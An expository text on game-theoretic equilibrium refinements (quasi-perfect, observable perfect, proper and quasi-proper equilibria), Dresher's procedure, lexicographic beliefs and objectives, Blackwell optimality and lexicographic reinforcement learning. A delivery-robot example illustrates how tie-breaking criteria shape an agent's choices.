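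The assumption that the machine makes no errors has to be right, because this definition does not constrain what the machine does after one. In the stop-or-continue game, the definition allows a machine to stop while planning to take the 0 if it ever continued. Farina and Sandholm acknowledge that their concept does not provide sequential rationality in the usual sense, which covers both players.

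They also warn against using one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium outside zero-sum games. In one example, Black can accept 0, which gives White 2, or go on, in which case White chooses between 1 for each player and −1 for each. White would like Black to expect the −1 and accept 0, but the threat is empty because carrying it out would hurt White too. If Black had to go on with even a tiny probability, White's only sensible plan would be to choose 1 each, and Black would then prefer to go on. But if Black is the machine, it never goes on by mistake. If it accepts 0, White never has to carry out the threat, so a one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium can have the machine give in. Zero-sum games avoid this problem because no action in them can hurt both players.

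Ganzfried's *observable perfect equilibrium* narrows the mistakes further, to those an agent has actually seen. Suppose Player 1 has some private information τ, such as a hand of cards, and makes a move $a_1$ that Player 2 did not expect. Player 2 then adds a single constraint to the game,

$$\sum_{\tau} \sigma_1(\tau, a_1) \ge \varepsilon,$$

where $\sigma_1(\tau,a_1)$ is the probability of that move with information τ. Player 1 must make the observed move sometimes, but is otherwise as rational as possible. Player 2's response comes from the limit as ε shrinks to zero, and after another surprise Player 2 can repeat the calculation.

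Ganzfried tests this on a simple poker game. Each player puts in 50 cents. Player 1 is equally likely to hold a winning or a losing hand, and bets 0, 1 or 2 dollars. Player 2 can't see the hand and either calls or folds. In equilibrium Player 1 never bets 1 dollar, so Player 2 can call that bet with any probability α from 1/2 to 2/3.

Extensive-form perfection, quasi-perfection and the one-sided version all allow this whole range, because each lets the analyst choose how often Player 1 slips with each hand. If Player 1 slips twice as often with a winning hand as with a losing one, calling loses $1.50 two thirds of the time and wins $1.50 otherwise. The average loss is 50 cents, the same as folding, so every α is a best response.

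The observable version selects one value. Relative to playing correctly, betting 1 dollar costs Player 1

$$\tfrac{2}{3}-\alpha \ \text{ with a winning hand} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\alpha - 1 \ \text{ with a losing hand}.$$

If Player 1 has to bet 1 dollar occasionally, Player 1 will do it with whichever hand costs less to misplay. When α is below 5/9, that is the losing hand, so every 1-dollar bet is a bluff and Player 2 should always call. When α is above 5/9, it is the winning hand, so Player 2 should always fold. Only α = 5/9 is consistent with Player 2's response, and it earns Player 2 an extra 1/9 of a dollar whichever hand Player 1 misplayed. At α = 1/2, Player 2 would gain 1/6 of a dollar from a misplayed winning hand and nothing from a misplayed losing one.

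This makes 5/9 a sensible hedge for someone who knows nothing about the opponent. But Ganzfried notes that a person who bets 1 dollar may well believe it is the right amount, and then calling half the time is the more natural response. Information about the mistakes people make could therefore justify a different choice.

Ganzfried also sees no reason to restrict the concept to zero-sum games. In Farina and Sandholm's example, it removes White's threat once White has seen Black continue. But Black moves first and has no mistakes to observe, so a machine playing Black could still give in to the threat.

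### The robot with vanishing slips

To apply these definitions to the robot, we can model its slips as actions of its own. After choosing the ledge, it either walks on safely or slips and loses the parcel. On the hall and vase routes, a first slip leads to another decision, where the robot either recovers or slips again and loses the parcel. If it slips with probability ε at each of these decisions, its chances of delivering are

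$$\text{ledge: } 1-\varepsilon, \qquad \text{hall: } 1-\varepsilon^2, \qquad \text{vase: } 1-\varepsilon^2.$$

With ε at 1%, that is 99% for the ledge and 99.99% for the others. Extensive-form perfection with equal slip rates therefore rules out the ledge. A quasi-perfect robot expects no slips of its own, and there are no other players who might slip, so it values all three routes at 1.

| Definition | Mistakes that affect a choice | Stop or move on? | Robot with equal slip rates |
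|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | none, except through beliefs | either | any route |
| Extensive-form perfect | everyone's | stop | hall or vase |
| Quasi-perfect | other players' | either | any route |
| Perfect quasi-perfect | everyone's, one's own being far rarer | stop | hall or vase |
| One-sided quasi-perfect | the imperfect opponent's | either | any route |
| Observable perfect | those already seen in opponents | either | any route |

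Quasi-perfection requires a robot that has slipped once in the hall to try to recover, whereas the one-sided definition would let it give up. But quasi-perfection gives the robot no reason to avoid the ledge in the first place.

The added assumption of equal slip rates excludes the ledge. Ganzfried points out that the minimum probabilities need not all shrink at the same speed. A constant factor doesn't change the result. If the robot slips a hundred times less often on the ledge than in the hall, it delivers by the ledge with probability 1 − ε/100, and the hall is better once ε falls below 1%. But if the slip rate on the ledge is ε³, the robot delivers by the ledge with probability 1 − ε³, which is better than the hall for every ε below 1. Extensive-form perfection accepts an equilibrium that passes for at least one sequence of trembles, so without the added assumption it also accepts always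 taking the ledge.

Slip rates can also settle the choice between the hall and the vase route, regardless of the vase. If the robot slips with probability 0.9ε at each decision on the vase route, that route delivers with probability 1 − 0.81ε², slightly more than the hall, so the robot takes it and breaks a vase on every trip.

The designer therefore has to describe how often and where the robot slips. If the designer knows the actual rates, they can model the slips as chance events with those probabilities, and ordinary maximisation will take them into account.

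## What changes if costlier mistakes are assumed to be rarer?

Adding a bad option to a game can make a poor equilibrium trembling-hand perfect. Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, gave a three-by-three example of this and proposed a remedy. The example contains the game in which two robots have to choose the same door. Suppose the building also has a cellar door, and both robots suffer damage if either one uses it:

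| | Front | Back | Cellar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Front** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
| **Back** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| **Cellar** | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

The new door makes it a perfect equilibrium for both robots to go to the back, even though going to the cellar is never better than going to the back and is usually worse. Without the door, perfection excluded that equilibrium. Suppose each robot intends to go to the back but slips to the front 1% of the time and to the cellar 1% of the time. These are equal trembles, which Dán (2025) uses in *Computational Game Theory*. The other robot then earns on average −0.08 at the front, −0.07 at the back and −7.02 in the cellar. The back is best, and it remains best as the slip rates shrink together.

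If a robot's partner slips to the front with probability $f$ and to the cellar with probability $c$, the front is better than the back by

$$(f - 9c) - (-7c) = f - 2c.$$

The poor equilibrium therefore requires slips to the cellar to be at least half as common as slips to the front. This assumption is odd, because a slip to the cellar lowers a robot's payoff by about 7, while a slip to the front lowers it by almost nothing.

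### Myerson's definition

Myerson assumed that players are far less likely to make the costlier of two mistakes. A set of strategies is *ε-proper* if it is fully mixed and, whenever strategy $s$ earns player $i$ less than strategy $s'$ against what the others are doing,

$$\sigma_i(s) \le \varepsilon\,\sigma_i(s').$$

A *proper equilibrium* is a limit of ε-proper strategies as ε shrinks to zero. Perfect equilibrium can be defined equivalently in the same way, except that each inferior strategy only needs a probability below ε. If a player has three strategies worth 3, 2 and 1, perfection caps the probabilities of the second and third at ε each, and properness lowers the cap on the third to about ε².

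Suppose that in some ε-proper strategies both robots almost always go to the back. The front and the back are then both worth about 0, and the cellar about −7. Each robot must therefore go to the cellar at most ε times as often as to the front, so $c \le \varepsilon f$. The front's advantage over the back is then at least $(1-2\varepsilon)f$, which is positive for any ε below one half. Because the back is worse than the front, the definition allows a robot to go there at most ε times as often as to the front. This contradicts the supposition, so the equilibrium at the back is not proper.

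Myerson proved that every finite game has a proper equilibrium and that every proper equilibrium is perfect. Wolitzky (2024) sketches the existence proof in *Lecture 2*. For a fixed ε, each pure strategy has a minimum probability, small enough that the required ratios can still hold. Whatever the other players do, a player's mixed strategies that satisfy the inequalities then form a non-empty, closed and convex set. The rest of the proof follows Selten's for perfect equilibria.

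The poor equilibrium in the robots' game disappears under a much weaker assumption than this definition makes. Slips to the cellar only have to be a little less than half as common as slips to the front.

### Preparing for a mistake that should never happen

Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*, show what properness does when one player has nothing to lose. In their version of penny matching, Bob hides a penny heads up or tails up, and Alice wins it if she guesses correctly. Alice can only gain, so Bob would rather not play. In *parsimonious* penny matching, Bob can also tease Alice by only pretending to hide a penny. Alice's winnings are:

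| | Bob hides heads | Bob hides tails | Bob teases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guess heads** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Guess tails** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Bob should always tease, and Alice then wins nothing whatever she guesses. Either guess is optimal for her, and so is any mixture of the two. Perfection rules out none of these strategies, because neither guess is weakly dominated and Alice remains indifferent if Bob mistakenly plays heads and tails equally often.

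Under properness, Alice must guess heads and tails equally often. Suppose she guesses heads more often. Then hiding the penny heads up is worse for Bob than hiding it tails up, so he does it at most ε times as often. That makes tails the better guess, so Alice must guess heads at most ε times as often as tails, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out her guessing tails more often.

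Miltersen and Sørensen reach this answer with linear programs. Let $h$ and $t$ be the probabilities with which Alice guesses heads and tails. The first program finds the value of the game, with one constraint for each of Bob's options:

$$\max z \quad\text{subject to}\quad h \ge z,\quad t \ge z,\quad 0 \ge z,\quad h+t=1,\quad h,t \ge 0.$$

The third constraint, for teasing, limits $z$ to 0, and every choice of $h$ and $t$ achieves this. A second program then looks for Bob's mistakes, which are the options that can give Alice more than the value while she still plays optimally:

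$$\max\; p_1+p_2+p_3 \quad\text{subject to}\quad h \ge p_1,\quad t \ge p_2,\quad 0 \ge p_3,\quad 0 \le p_k \le 1,\quad h,t \ge 0.$$

Here $h$ and $t$ don't have to add up to 1, so the program can scale any positive gain up to 1. The solution has $p_1 = p_2 = 1$ and $p_3 = 0$, so hiding the penny either way is a mistake and teasing is not.

In the second round, Alice still has to secure 0 against teasing, which she does automatically, and she maximises her least gain from the two mistakes:

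$$\max z \quad\text{subject to}\quad h \ge z,\quad t \ge z,\quad h+t=1,\quad h,t \ge 0.$$

The only solution is $h = t = 1/2$, with $z = 1/2$. The program then looks again for options that could give Alice more than this. After subtracting the new value of 1/2 from her winnings, the constraints are

$$\tfrac12 h - \tfrac12 t \ge p_1, \qquad \tfrac12 t - \tfrac12 h \ge p_2.$$

The left-hand sides add up to zero, so $p_1$ and $p_2$ must both be zero. There is nothing more to exploit, so the procedure stops.

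### Dresher's procedure

These programs are an efficient version of a procedure that Melvin Dresher published in a 1961 textbook on game theory. For a zero-sum game in table form, it works as follows:

1. Find all the strategies that guarantee the player the value of the game.
2. If these strategies all earn the same as one another against each of the opponent's remaining options, stop and use any of them.
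3. Otherwise, assume that the opponent makes a mistake. Keep only the options against which at least one of the tied strategies earns more than the current value.
4. Among the tied strategies, keep those that maximise the least gain from these mistakes. Treat that gain as the new value and return to step 2.

Eric van Damme proved that if both players choose their strategies in this way, the result is a proper equilibrium.

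Parsimonious penny matching needs only one round after the value is found. To see why a game might need more, suppose Bob can also make a small mistake that gives Alice a tenth of a penny whatever she guesses. Her least gain from a mistake is now at most a tenth of a penny, and she gets this by guessing heads with any probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The next round sets the small mistake aside, because Alice can never gain more than a tenth of a penny from it, and maximises her least gain from the other two mistakes. She does this by again guessing heads and tails with equal probability.

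Each round preserves what earlier rounds secured, so the procedure works like a ranked list of objectives. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) characterises proper equilibrium in general by giving players ranked beliefs.

### Matching pennies on Christmas morning

Quasi-perfection prevents most of the foolish replies to gifts that game-solving programs produce, but Miltersen and Sørensen found one that it allows. Bob hides a penny, this time without the option of teasing. Before Alice guesses, he may openly give her another penny as a present. Bob should never give the present, and both players should choose heads or tails with equal probability. When Miltersen and Sørensen solved the game with the program Gambit, Alice's strategy in the solution was to guess heads or tails with equal probability if she received no present, but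 always to guess heads if she did.

This strategy is optimal because Bob can't profit from it. If he hides the penny tails up and gives the present, he pays 1 penny instead of the usual average of half a penny. But after a present, guessing heads or tails with equal probability would earn Alice 1.5 pennies on average however Bob hid the coin, whereas always guessing heads earns her only 1 if the coin is tails up.

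Quasi-perfection allows Alice to guess heads because the analyst can choose how often Bob makes each mistake. If Bob gives presents by mistake equally often after hiding heads and after hiding tails, Alice learns nothing about the coin from the present, and any guess is right half the time.

Under properness, Alice's own guesses determine which of Bob's mistakes is more common. Let $g$ be the probability that she guesses heads after a present. Bob's two mistaken plans cost him

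$$\text{heads and a present: } 1+g, \qquad \text{tails and a present: } 2-g.$$

If $g$ is above one half, the first plan costs more, so the coin is almost always tails up when Bob gives a present, and Alice should guess tails. If $g$ is below one half, she should guess heads, so only $g = 1/2$ is consistent. In effect, Alice assumes that Bob made a mistake in giving her the present but will still exploit any bias in her guesses.

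### Up or down?

Properness can also break ties when players see every move. In a game that Miltersen and Sørensen call "Up or Down?", Player 1 moves first. After either move, Player 2 can choose a payoff of 0, so the value of the game is 0 and both moves are optimal. But if Player 2 makes a mistake, Player 1 wins 1 after going up and 2 after going down.

Going down looks better, but the only proper strategy is to go up two thirds of the time. Let $u$ and $d$ be the probabilities of going up and down. A plan to make the mistake after "up" costs Player 2 $u$ on average, and a plan to make it after "down" costs $2d$. Dresher's procedure maximises the smaller of these:

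$$\max\,\min(u,\,2d) \quad\text{subject to}\quad u+d=1.$$

Player 1 does best by setting $u = 2d$, which gives $u = 2/3$ and $d = 1/3$. Player 1 then gains 2/3 on average from either mistake. If $d$ were larger, the mistake after "down" would hurt Player 2 more, so Player 2 would almost never make it, and Player 1 would do better by going up.

The same rule covers more than two moves. If all the moves guarantee the same value and a mistake after move $j$ is worth $g_j$, Player 1 chooses move $j$ with probability

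$$\frac{1/g_j}{\sum_k 1/g_k}.$$

The more Player 1 would gain from a mistake, the less often Player 1 gives the opponent a chance to make it. In longer games, Miltersen and Sørensen calculate the gains $g_j$ by working backwards through the tree. In tic-tac-toe, where every opening leads to a draw with best play, Player 1 then opens in the centre with a probability of only 1/13, or about 7.7%, compared with 11.1% if Player 1 chose among the nine squares at random.

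### Is this good advice?

Miltersen and Sørensen justify the mixture by supposing that Player 2 can't avoid all mistakes but can decide beforehand which position to train for. If Player 1 always went down, Player 2 would train only for the position after "down". They compare the mixture to the way chess experts vary their openings against one another, even though chess has no hidden information.

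This makes sense against an opponent who studies Player 1's strategy and can choose where to be careful. Against other opponents, the proper strategy can earn much less than always going down. Suppose Player 2 makes mistakes at the same small rate $q$ after either move. Always going down earns $2q$ on average, while the proper mixture earns $\tfrac43 q$. If a mistake after "down" were worth 100 instead of 2, the proper strategy would go down less than 1% of the time and earn about $2q$, while always going down would earn $100q$. The advice for Christmas morning is easier to accept, because guessing evenly loses nothing unless Alice has evidence about how Bob hid the coin.

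The definition also makes worse mistakes infinitely rarer in the limit, which is hard to justify. Wolitzky points out that players who try harder to avoid worse mistakes should make them less often, but not infinitely less often. In *Evolution and Refinement with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, Weibull and van Damme (1999) studied players who can reduce their error rates through effort. The resulting refinement is logically independent of both perfection and properness, so this kind of effort does not justify Myerson's definition.

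The numbers in "Up or Down?" depend on this part of the definition. Suppose instead that Player 2's error rate in each position is inversely proportional to the cost of planning to err there. The error rates are then $k/u$ after "up" and $k/(2d)$ after "down", for some small $k$. Going up earns $k/u$ and going down earns $2 \times k/(2d) = k/d$, so Player 1 should go each way half the time. By contrast, the robots' equilibrium at the back door disappears under either assumption.

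Because properness depends only on how mistakes rank by payoff, tiny payoff differences can have large effects. In Hillas and Kohlberg's game, Player 1 should choose Top, and Player 2 prefers Left if slips to Middle are more common than slips to Bottom. Middle and Bottom both earn Player 1 nothing, so properness doesn't determine which slip is rarer, and Player 2 may choose either Left or Right. If Middle earned 0.01, slips to Bottom would be negligible compared with slips to Middle, and Left would be the only proper choice. If Middle earned −0.01, the only proper choice would be Right, which would lower Player 1's payoff at Top from 2 to 1.

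Changing how the game is written down can also matter. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, Player 1 can opt out, which gives both players 2, or choose A or B at the same time as Player 2. Both get 3 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Player 1 opting out while Player 2 plans to choose B is a proper equilibrium. Player 1 would lose less by mistakenly choosing B than A, so B is the more likely mistake and Player 2 is right to prepare for it.

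We can now add a fourth row for Player 1, "opt out with probability 2/3 and choose A with probability 1/3". Player 1 could already randomise this way, so the row adds nothing new. But it earns 4/3 against B, compared with 1 for choosing B, so it becomes the mistake that loses Player 1 the least. Player 2 should now prepare for A, and the equilibrium is no longer proper. Myerson's definition therefore handles the cellar door example but is still sensitive to some other additions that ought to be harmless.

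Kleppe, Borm and Hendrickx (2012), in *A Strategic Foundation for Proper Equilibrium*, object that the definition imposes an order on the mistakes without explaining why players would follow it. They replace mistakes with blocked actions. Each of a player's actions is unavailable with the same small probability ε, so the player ranks them all in advance and uses the first available one. The player takes the first choice with probability 1 − ε, the second with probability ε(1 − ε), and so on. Because players want the best available reply, they put actions with lower expected payoffs lower on the list.

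With two players, deliberate rankings lead to exactly the proper equilibria. With three or more, they can exclude some proper equilibria, because properness lets the analyst coordinate the players' unlikely mistakes in ways that the rankings do not allow. In parsimonious penny matching, Bob's first choice is to tease, and his back-up is whichever way of hiding the penny Alice guesses less often. Rankings are a good model of a robot that takes its second choice when it finds a route closed, but not of one that takes the wrong route by mistake.

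Properness also doesn't describe a player who misjudges how bad an action is. KataGo made this kind of error when it passed with doomed stones still on the board. Properness ranks mistakes by how much payoff they actually lose, so that pass would be extremely unlikely under it.

A designer can justify Dresher's procedure without any theory of mistakes. The procedure guarantees the value of the game, then makes the smallest gain from any opponent's mistake as large as possible. This is a cautious choice for a program that knows nothing about its opponent. A program with records of opponents' mistakes can usually gain more by preparing for those.

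### Whole plans or single decisions?

In a game tree, the definition of proper equilibrium can compare complete plans or the actions at a single decision. So far we have compared complete plans, which is called *normal-form* properness. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding a normal-form proper equilibrium of a game tree is no harder, in complexity terms, than finding a Nash equilibrium.

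Comparing plans produces sensible play after a mistake. A plan with one mistake followed by good play earns more than a plan with the same mistake followed by another, so the second plan is far less likely. An opponent who sees the first mistake can therefore expect good play from then on. Wolitzky cites a theorem by Kohlberg and Mertens that a proper equilibrium of a table gives a sequential equilibrium in every game tree that reduces to that table.

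*Extensive-form* properness instead compares the actions at each decision separately and holds everything else fixed, including the player's own later slips. Ganzfried shows the difference with the stop-or-continue game. Extensive-form properness requires the player to stop, as extensive-form perfection does. Three of the four complete plans, however, earn exactly 1:

| Plan | Payoff | Probability proportional to |
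|---|---|---|
| Stop, and take the 1 if play continued | 1 | η |
| Stop, and take the 0 if play continued | 1 | η |
| Move on and take the 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move on and take the 0 | 0 | η² |

These probabilities are η-proper, because the only inferior plan is at most η times as likely as each of the others. As η shrinks to zero, the player always moves on and takes the 1, so normal-form properness allows this too. (Wolitzky's slides state that a proper equilibrium is always perfect when a separate agent makes each decision, but this game is a counterexample.)

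Hansen and Lund (2021), in *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium*, point out that Mertens's voting example also counts against extensive-form properness. Every extensive-form proper equilibrium is extensive-form perfect, so in that game it involves a weakly dominated strategy. Van Damme's *quasi-proper equilibrium* avoids this by evaluating each action as if the player will make no further mistakes of their own. Let $K_h(a)$ be the highest payoff a player can expect after taking action $a$ at information set $h$. If $K_h(a) < K_h(a')$, the probability of $a$ at $h$ must be at most ε times the probability of $a'$. Every normal-form proper equilibrium is quasi-proper, and every quasi-proper equilibrium is quasi-perfect.

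Neither of the decision-by-decision versions solves the Christmas game. Hansen and Lund note that quasi-properness is the same as quasi-perfection when every decision has only two options, as in that game. Each decision then has only one possible mistake, so there is no costlier mistake to compare it with. Alice needs to compare presents Bob gives after hiding heads with presents he gives after hiding tails, but he makes those mistakes at different decisions.

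| Version | What it compares | Stop or move on? | Alice's guess after a present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-form proper | complete plans | either | heads half the time |
| Extensive-form proper | actions at one decision, allowing for the player's own later slips | stop | any |
| Quasi-proper | actions at one decision, followed by the best continuation | either | any |

If the delivery robot's slips are modelled as actions, normal-form properness and quasi-properness both allow the ledge, because a plan to take it and walk safely earns 1. Extensive-form properness makes the robot account for its slips, but it limits the probability of a slip only relative to that of the better action at the same decision, so it still allows the ledge if slips there are rare enough compared with slips in the hall. Extending the principle across decisions could even favour the ledge, because a slip there is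 worse than a first slip in the hall and so would be assumed to be rarer. But if the robot slips because its wheels lose their grip, how bad a fall would be doesn't make slipping less likely.

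## Can a ranked list of objectives break ties instead?

Without assuming any mistakes, a designer can break ties by adding further objectives and ranking them. A *lexicographic* choice compares options on the first objective, moves to the second only if they tie on the first, and so on, just as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. Formally, a list of values $u = (u_1,\dots,u_d)$ beats a list $v$ if $u_k > v_k$ at the first position $k$ where they differ. If the delivery robot ranks delivery first and unbroken vases second, it rejects the vase route. The ledge and the hall stay tied because both deliver the parcel and spare the vase.

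Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the maximisation of a single expected utility from four axioms. As Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) explain in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a strict ranking of objectives violates only one of these, *continuity*. Suppose the robot most wants to deliver the parcel without breaking the vase, but would rather break the vase than lose the parcel. Continuity requires some risk of losing the parcel to be exactly as bad as certainly breaking the vase. A robot that ranks delivery strictly first would break the vase to avoid even a one-in-a-billion risk. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that a ranked list of expected utilities can represent any preferences that satisfy the other three axioms.

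### A vanishing tremble is a second-ranked belief

An agent can rank beliefs as well as objectives. In Blume and colleagues' account of equilibrium, each player has a ranked list of probability distributions over what the others will do. The player maximises expected payoff under the first distribution, uses the second to break ties, and continues down the list. The list has *full support* if every combination of the others' actions has positive probability under at least one distribution.

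In the game where two robots must choose the same door, suppose a robot's first belief is that its partner will go to the back, where both earn nothing. Its second belief is that the partner will go to the front.

| | First belief: partner at the back | Second belief: partner at the front |
|---|---|---|
| **Front** | 0 | 1 |
| **Back** | 0 | 0 |

The first belief leaves a tie, and the second breaks it in favour of the front. A tremble also breaks it that way, because any small chance that the partner goes to the front makes the front better. As that chance shrinks to zero, it decides only the comparisons that would otherwise be ties.

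For longer lists, Blume and colleagues combine the distributions $p_1, p_2, p_3, \dots$ into a single one,

$$(1-r_1)\,p_1 + r_1\big[(1-r_2)\,p_2 + r_2[(1-r_3)\,p_3 + \cdots]\big],$$

and let every $r$ shrink to zero. They prove that, for finitely many options, suitable sequences of this kind give exactly the same strict preferences as the ranked list. Conversely, every sequence of trembles has a subsequence that they can write in this form. In a two-player game, an equilibrium is therefore trembling-hand perfect exactly when ranked beliefs with full support can justify it. Two levels are enough, with the opponent's equilibrium strategy first and a suitable fully mixed strategy second.

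Proper equilibrium adds a condition on the order of the list. If an opponent strictly prefers one action to another, the player must treat the preferred action as infinitely more likely, so it must first appear higher in the list. In the game with the cellar door, a robot can justify staying at the back if its second belief is that its partner goes to the cellar. But the partner prefers the front to the cellar, so properness requires the front to appear higher in the list, and the equilibrium at the back fails.

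Equilibria that involve randomising need more care, because the second belief must also leave you indifferent between the actions you randomise over. Suppose that in matching pennies your opponent can also drop the coin, which earns you 1 if you showed heads and 0 if you showed tails. Dropping it is a mistake, but a second belief that the opponent certainly drops it would make you always show heads instead of randomising as the equilibrium requires. A second belief with probability 2/3 on dropping the coin and 1/3 on showing tails keeps you indifferent, because heads and tails then both earn 1/3. Blume and colleagues use a similar game to show that the same action may have to appear at several levels.

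With three or more players, the beliefs must also agree with one another and treat the players' actions as independent. Otherwise, in Kajii and Morris's three-player game, Player 1 could rank "both others make a mistake" above "exactly one does" and so could justify the action that perfection excludes. *Perfect equilibrium and lexicographic beliefs* (2002) ensures this independence by ranking beliefs about each player separately.

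Ranked beliefs answer the complaint that nobody has explained why players tremble. They don't require anyone to make a mistake, only that the player not rule anything out completely. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) point out in a companion paper, *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice under Uncertainty*, that ordinary expected utility allows weakly dominated choices and that ranked beliefs can exclude them. But someone still has to choose the second belief, just as someone has to choose the trembles in Hillas and Kohlberg's game.

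### Long-run average first, one-off losses second

Rankings can also settle ties between policies that run forever. Suppose policy A earns 1 on every step, and policy B does the same but also loses 100 on the first step. After $T$ steps, B's average is $1 - 100/T$, which approaches 1, so the two policies have the same long-run average. An agent that maximises only this average has no reason to avoid the loss.

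The remedy comes from the discounted value. If $g$ is a policy's long-run average, or *gain*, then

$$V_\gamma = \frac{g}{1-\gamma} + h + e(\gamma),$$

where $e(\gamma)$ goes to zero as the discount rate γ approaches 1. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace this expansion to David Blackwell's work in 1962. The middle term $h$ is the *bias*, the total amount by which the rewards exceed or fall short of the average over time. At γ = 0.99, the gain contributes 100 to both policies. A's bias is 0 and B's is −100, so their discounted values are 100 and 0. A *bias-optimal* policy has the highest bias among the policies with the highest gain, so it avoids the loss.

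Bias can leave ties too. If policy C takes the loss of 100 ten steps later than B, both have a gain of 1 and a bias of −100. But C's discounted value is higher by $100(1-\gamma^{10})$, which is 9.6 at γ = 0.99 and shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so the difference lies in the small terms. A *Blackwell-optimal* policy has the highest discounted value for every γ close enough to 1, so it settles ties in gain by bias, ties in bias by the next term, and so on. Blackwell proved that every finite problem has such a policy. Arthur Veinott later showed that the number of states limits how many terms of the expansion the agent has to compare.

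This might not help the robot. If the ledge takes ten steps and the hall takes twelve, the discounted rewards are $\gamma^{10}$ and $\gamma^{12}$. Both routes have a gain of 0 and a bias of 1, and the next term favours the shorter one. Under Blackwell optimality, the robot would therefore take the ledge.

### When a weighted sum does the same job

Most software maximises a single number, so designers often replace a ranking with a weighted sum

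$$U_1 + w\,U_2,$$

in which $w$ is small. With finitely many policies, this can reproduce the ranking exactly. Let δ be the smallest difference between two unequal values of $U_1$, and let $R$ be the range of $U_2$, its highest value minus its lowest. A policy that is better on $U_1$ leads by at least δ, and $U_2$ can reduce that lead by at most $wR$. The sum therefore follows the ranking whenever

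$$w < \frac{\delta}{R}.$$

Suppose a robot's available policies deliver 100, 99 or 95 parcels out of 100 and break between 0 and 20 vases. Then δ is 1 and $R$ is 20, so the penalty per broken vase must be less than 0.05 parcels. With a penalty of 0.04, a policy that delivers 100 parcels and breaks 20 vases scores 99.2, which is higher than the 99 scored by a policy that delivers 99 and breaks none. With a penalty of 0.06, the first policy scores 98.8 and ranks below the second.

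Discounting works like such a weight. Multiplying the discounted value by $1-\gamma$ gives $g + (1-\gamma)h$ plus smaller terms, so $1-\gamma$ is the weight on bias. Suppose policy D collects an extra 50 at the start but then earns only 0.9 per step, while A earns 1. A's gain is 0.1 higher and D's bias is 50 higher, so A has the higher discounted value only if $1-\gamma$ is below 0.002. At $\gamma = 0.99$, D is worth 140 and A only 100, although A earns more in the long run.

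The proof by Blume and colleagues contains a similar bound for trembles. If an action is better by $B$ under the first belief and worse by at most $L$ in every other case, a tremble of size $r$ leaves it better as long as $(1-r)B > rL$. In Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine's version of the two-door game, $B$ is 0.01 and $L$ is 1, so the limit on the chance of a slip is about 0.0099.

The bound can fail when policies vary continuously, because there may be no smallest gap. If the robot chooses a speed $s$ with $U_1 = -s^2$ and $U_2 = s$, the ranked list gives a speed of 0, but the weighted sum gives $w/2$, an error that shrinks with $w$ but is above zero for every positive $w$.

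Randomised policies can differ in expected deliveries by arbitrarily small amounts, so no weight reproduces the ranking of all policies, even if it selects the correct best policy. Suppose one policy always delivers 100 parcels and breaks 20 vases, while another breaks none but delivers 99 parcels instead of 100 once in a million runs. The first policy ranks higher under the ranked objectives, but the second scores higher under any weight above 0.00000005 per broken vase.

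In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove more generally that a single reward cannot order all policies as two ranked objectives would, unless one objective never varies or the two always agree or always conflict. They argue that this matters because training in complex environments rarely reaches the best policy, so the reward also has to compare imperfect policies correctly. This is a fair concern about training, but in the vase example most people would prefer the weighted sum's ordering.

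### Choosing an order for the robot

To choose between the ledge and the hall, the robot needs a criterion that depends on slips, such as the number of slips it takes to lose the parcel. Ranked beliefs lead to the same criterion. The robot's first belief might be that it never slips, its second that it slips once, and its third that it slips twice. The parcel then arrives by all three routes under the first belief, but only by the hall and the vase route under the second.

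The order of the criteria matters if the vase route is safer. Suppose it took three slips to lose the parcel there, so the robot could survive two:

| Ranking | Original routes | Vase route survives two slips |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery, vase | ledge or hall | ledge or hall |
| Delivery, vase, slips | hall | hall |
| Delivery, slips, vase | hall | vase route |

If avoiding slips ranks above protecting the vase, the robot breaks a vase on every trip to guard against a second slip that may almost never happen. If protecting the vase ranks first, the robot would take the ledge if the hall were closed, even though the vase route is much safer. Someone has to decide whether slips or broken vases are worse, because the delivery reward contains no information about that. Both rankings lead to the same choice on the original routes, so a designer who tested only those would not notice the difference.

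### Learning with ranked objectives

Zoltán Gábor and colleagues introduced a reinforcement-learning method for ranked objectives in 1998. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, generalised it and proved that several versions converge. Their value-based learner estimates the long-run value of each action separately for each objective. To choose an action, it works down the list:

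1. Keep the actions whose value on the first objective is within a tolerance τ of the best.
2. Among those, keep the actions within τ of the best on the second objective, and continue in the same way.
3. Choose at random among the actions that remain.

The proof of convergence requires τ to be positive but smaller than every difference between the values of two actions. This presumably means every nonzero difference, since no positive τ is small enough when two actions tie exactly. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a designer usually can't know the smallest difference in advance. They show that, for any τ, the eventual loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), because the agent may give up to τ at every step. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1, the robot's entire reward for a delivery.

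They also developed versions that adjust a policy directly. These improve the second objective while keeping the first within a small tolerance of the level it has reached, and raise the weight on the first whenever it falls too far. In effect, the algorithm searches for a suitable weight during training, so the designer doesn't have to calculate one.

Skalse and colleagues tested the methods with safety ranked above reward, running each algorithm ten times in each of three environments. In one, the agent had to cross a grid to a goal without entering unsafe squares, and each step had a 10% chance of moving it at random. The value-based learner was the safest there but earned no reward. Two policy-based versions were about as safe as the best competing methods and earned more. In a simulated road junction, every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random. The researchers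 describe this as failing gracefully, because the algorithms still increased their reward for reaching the destination.

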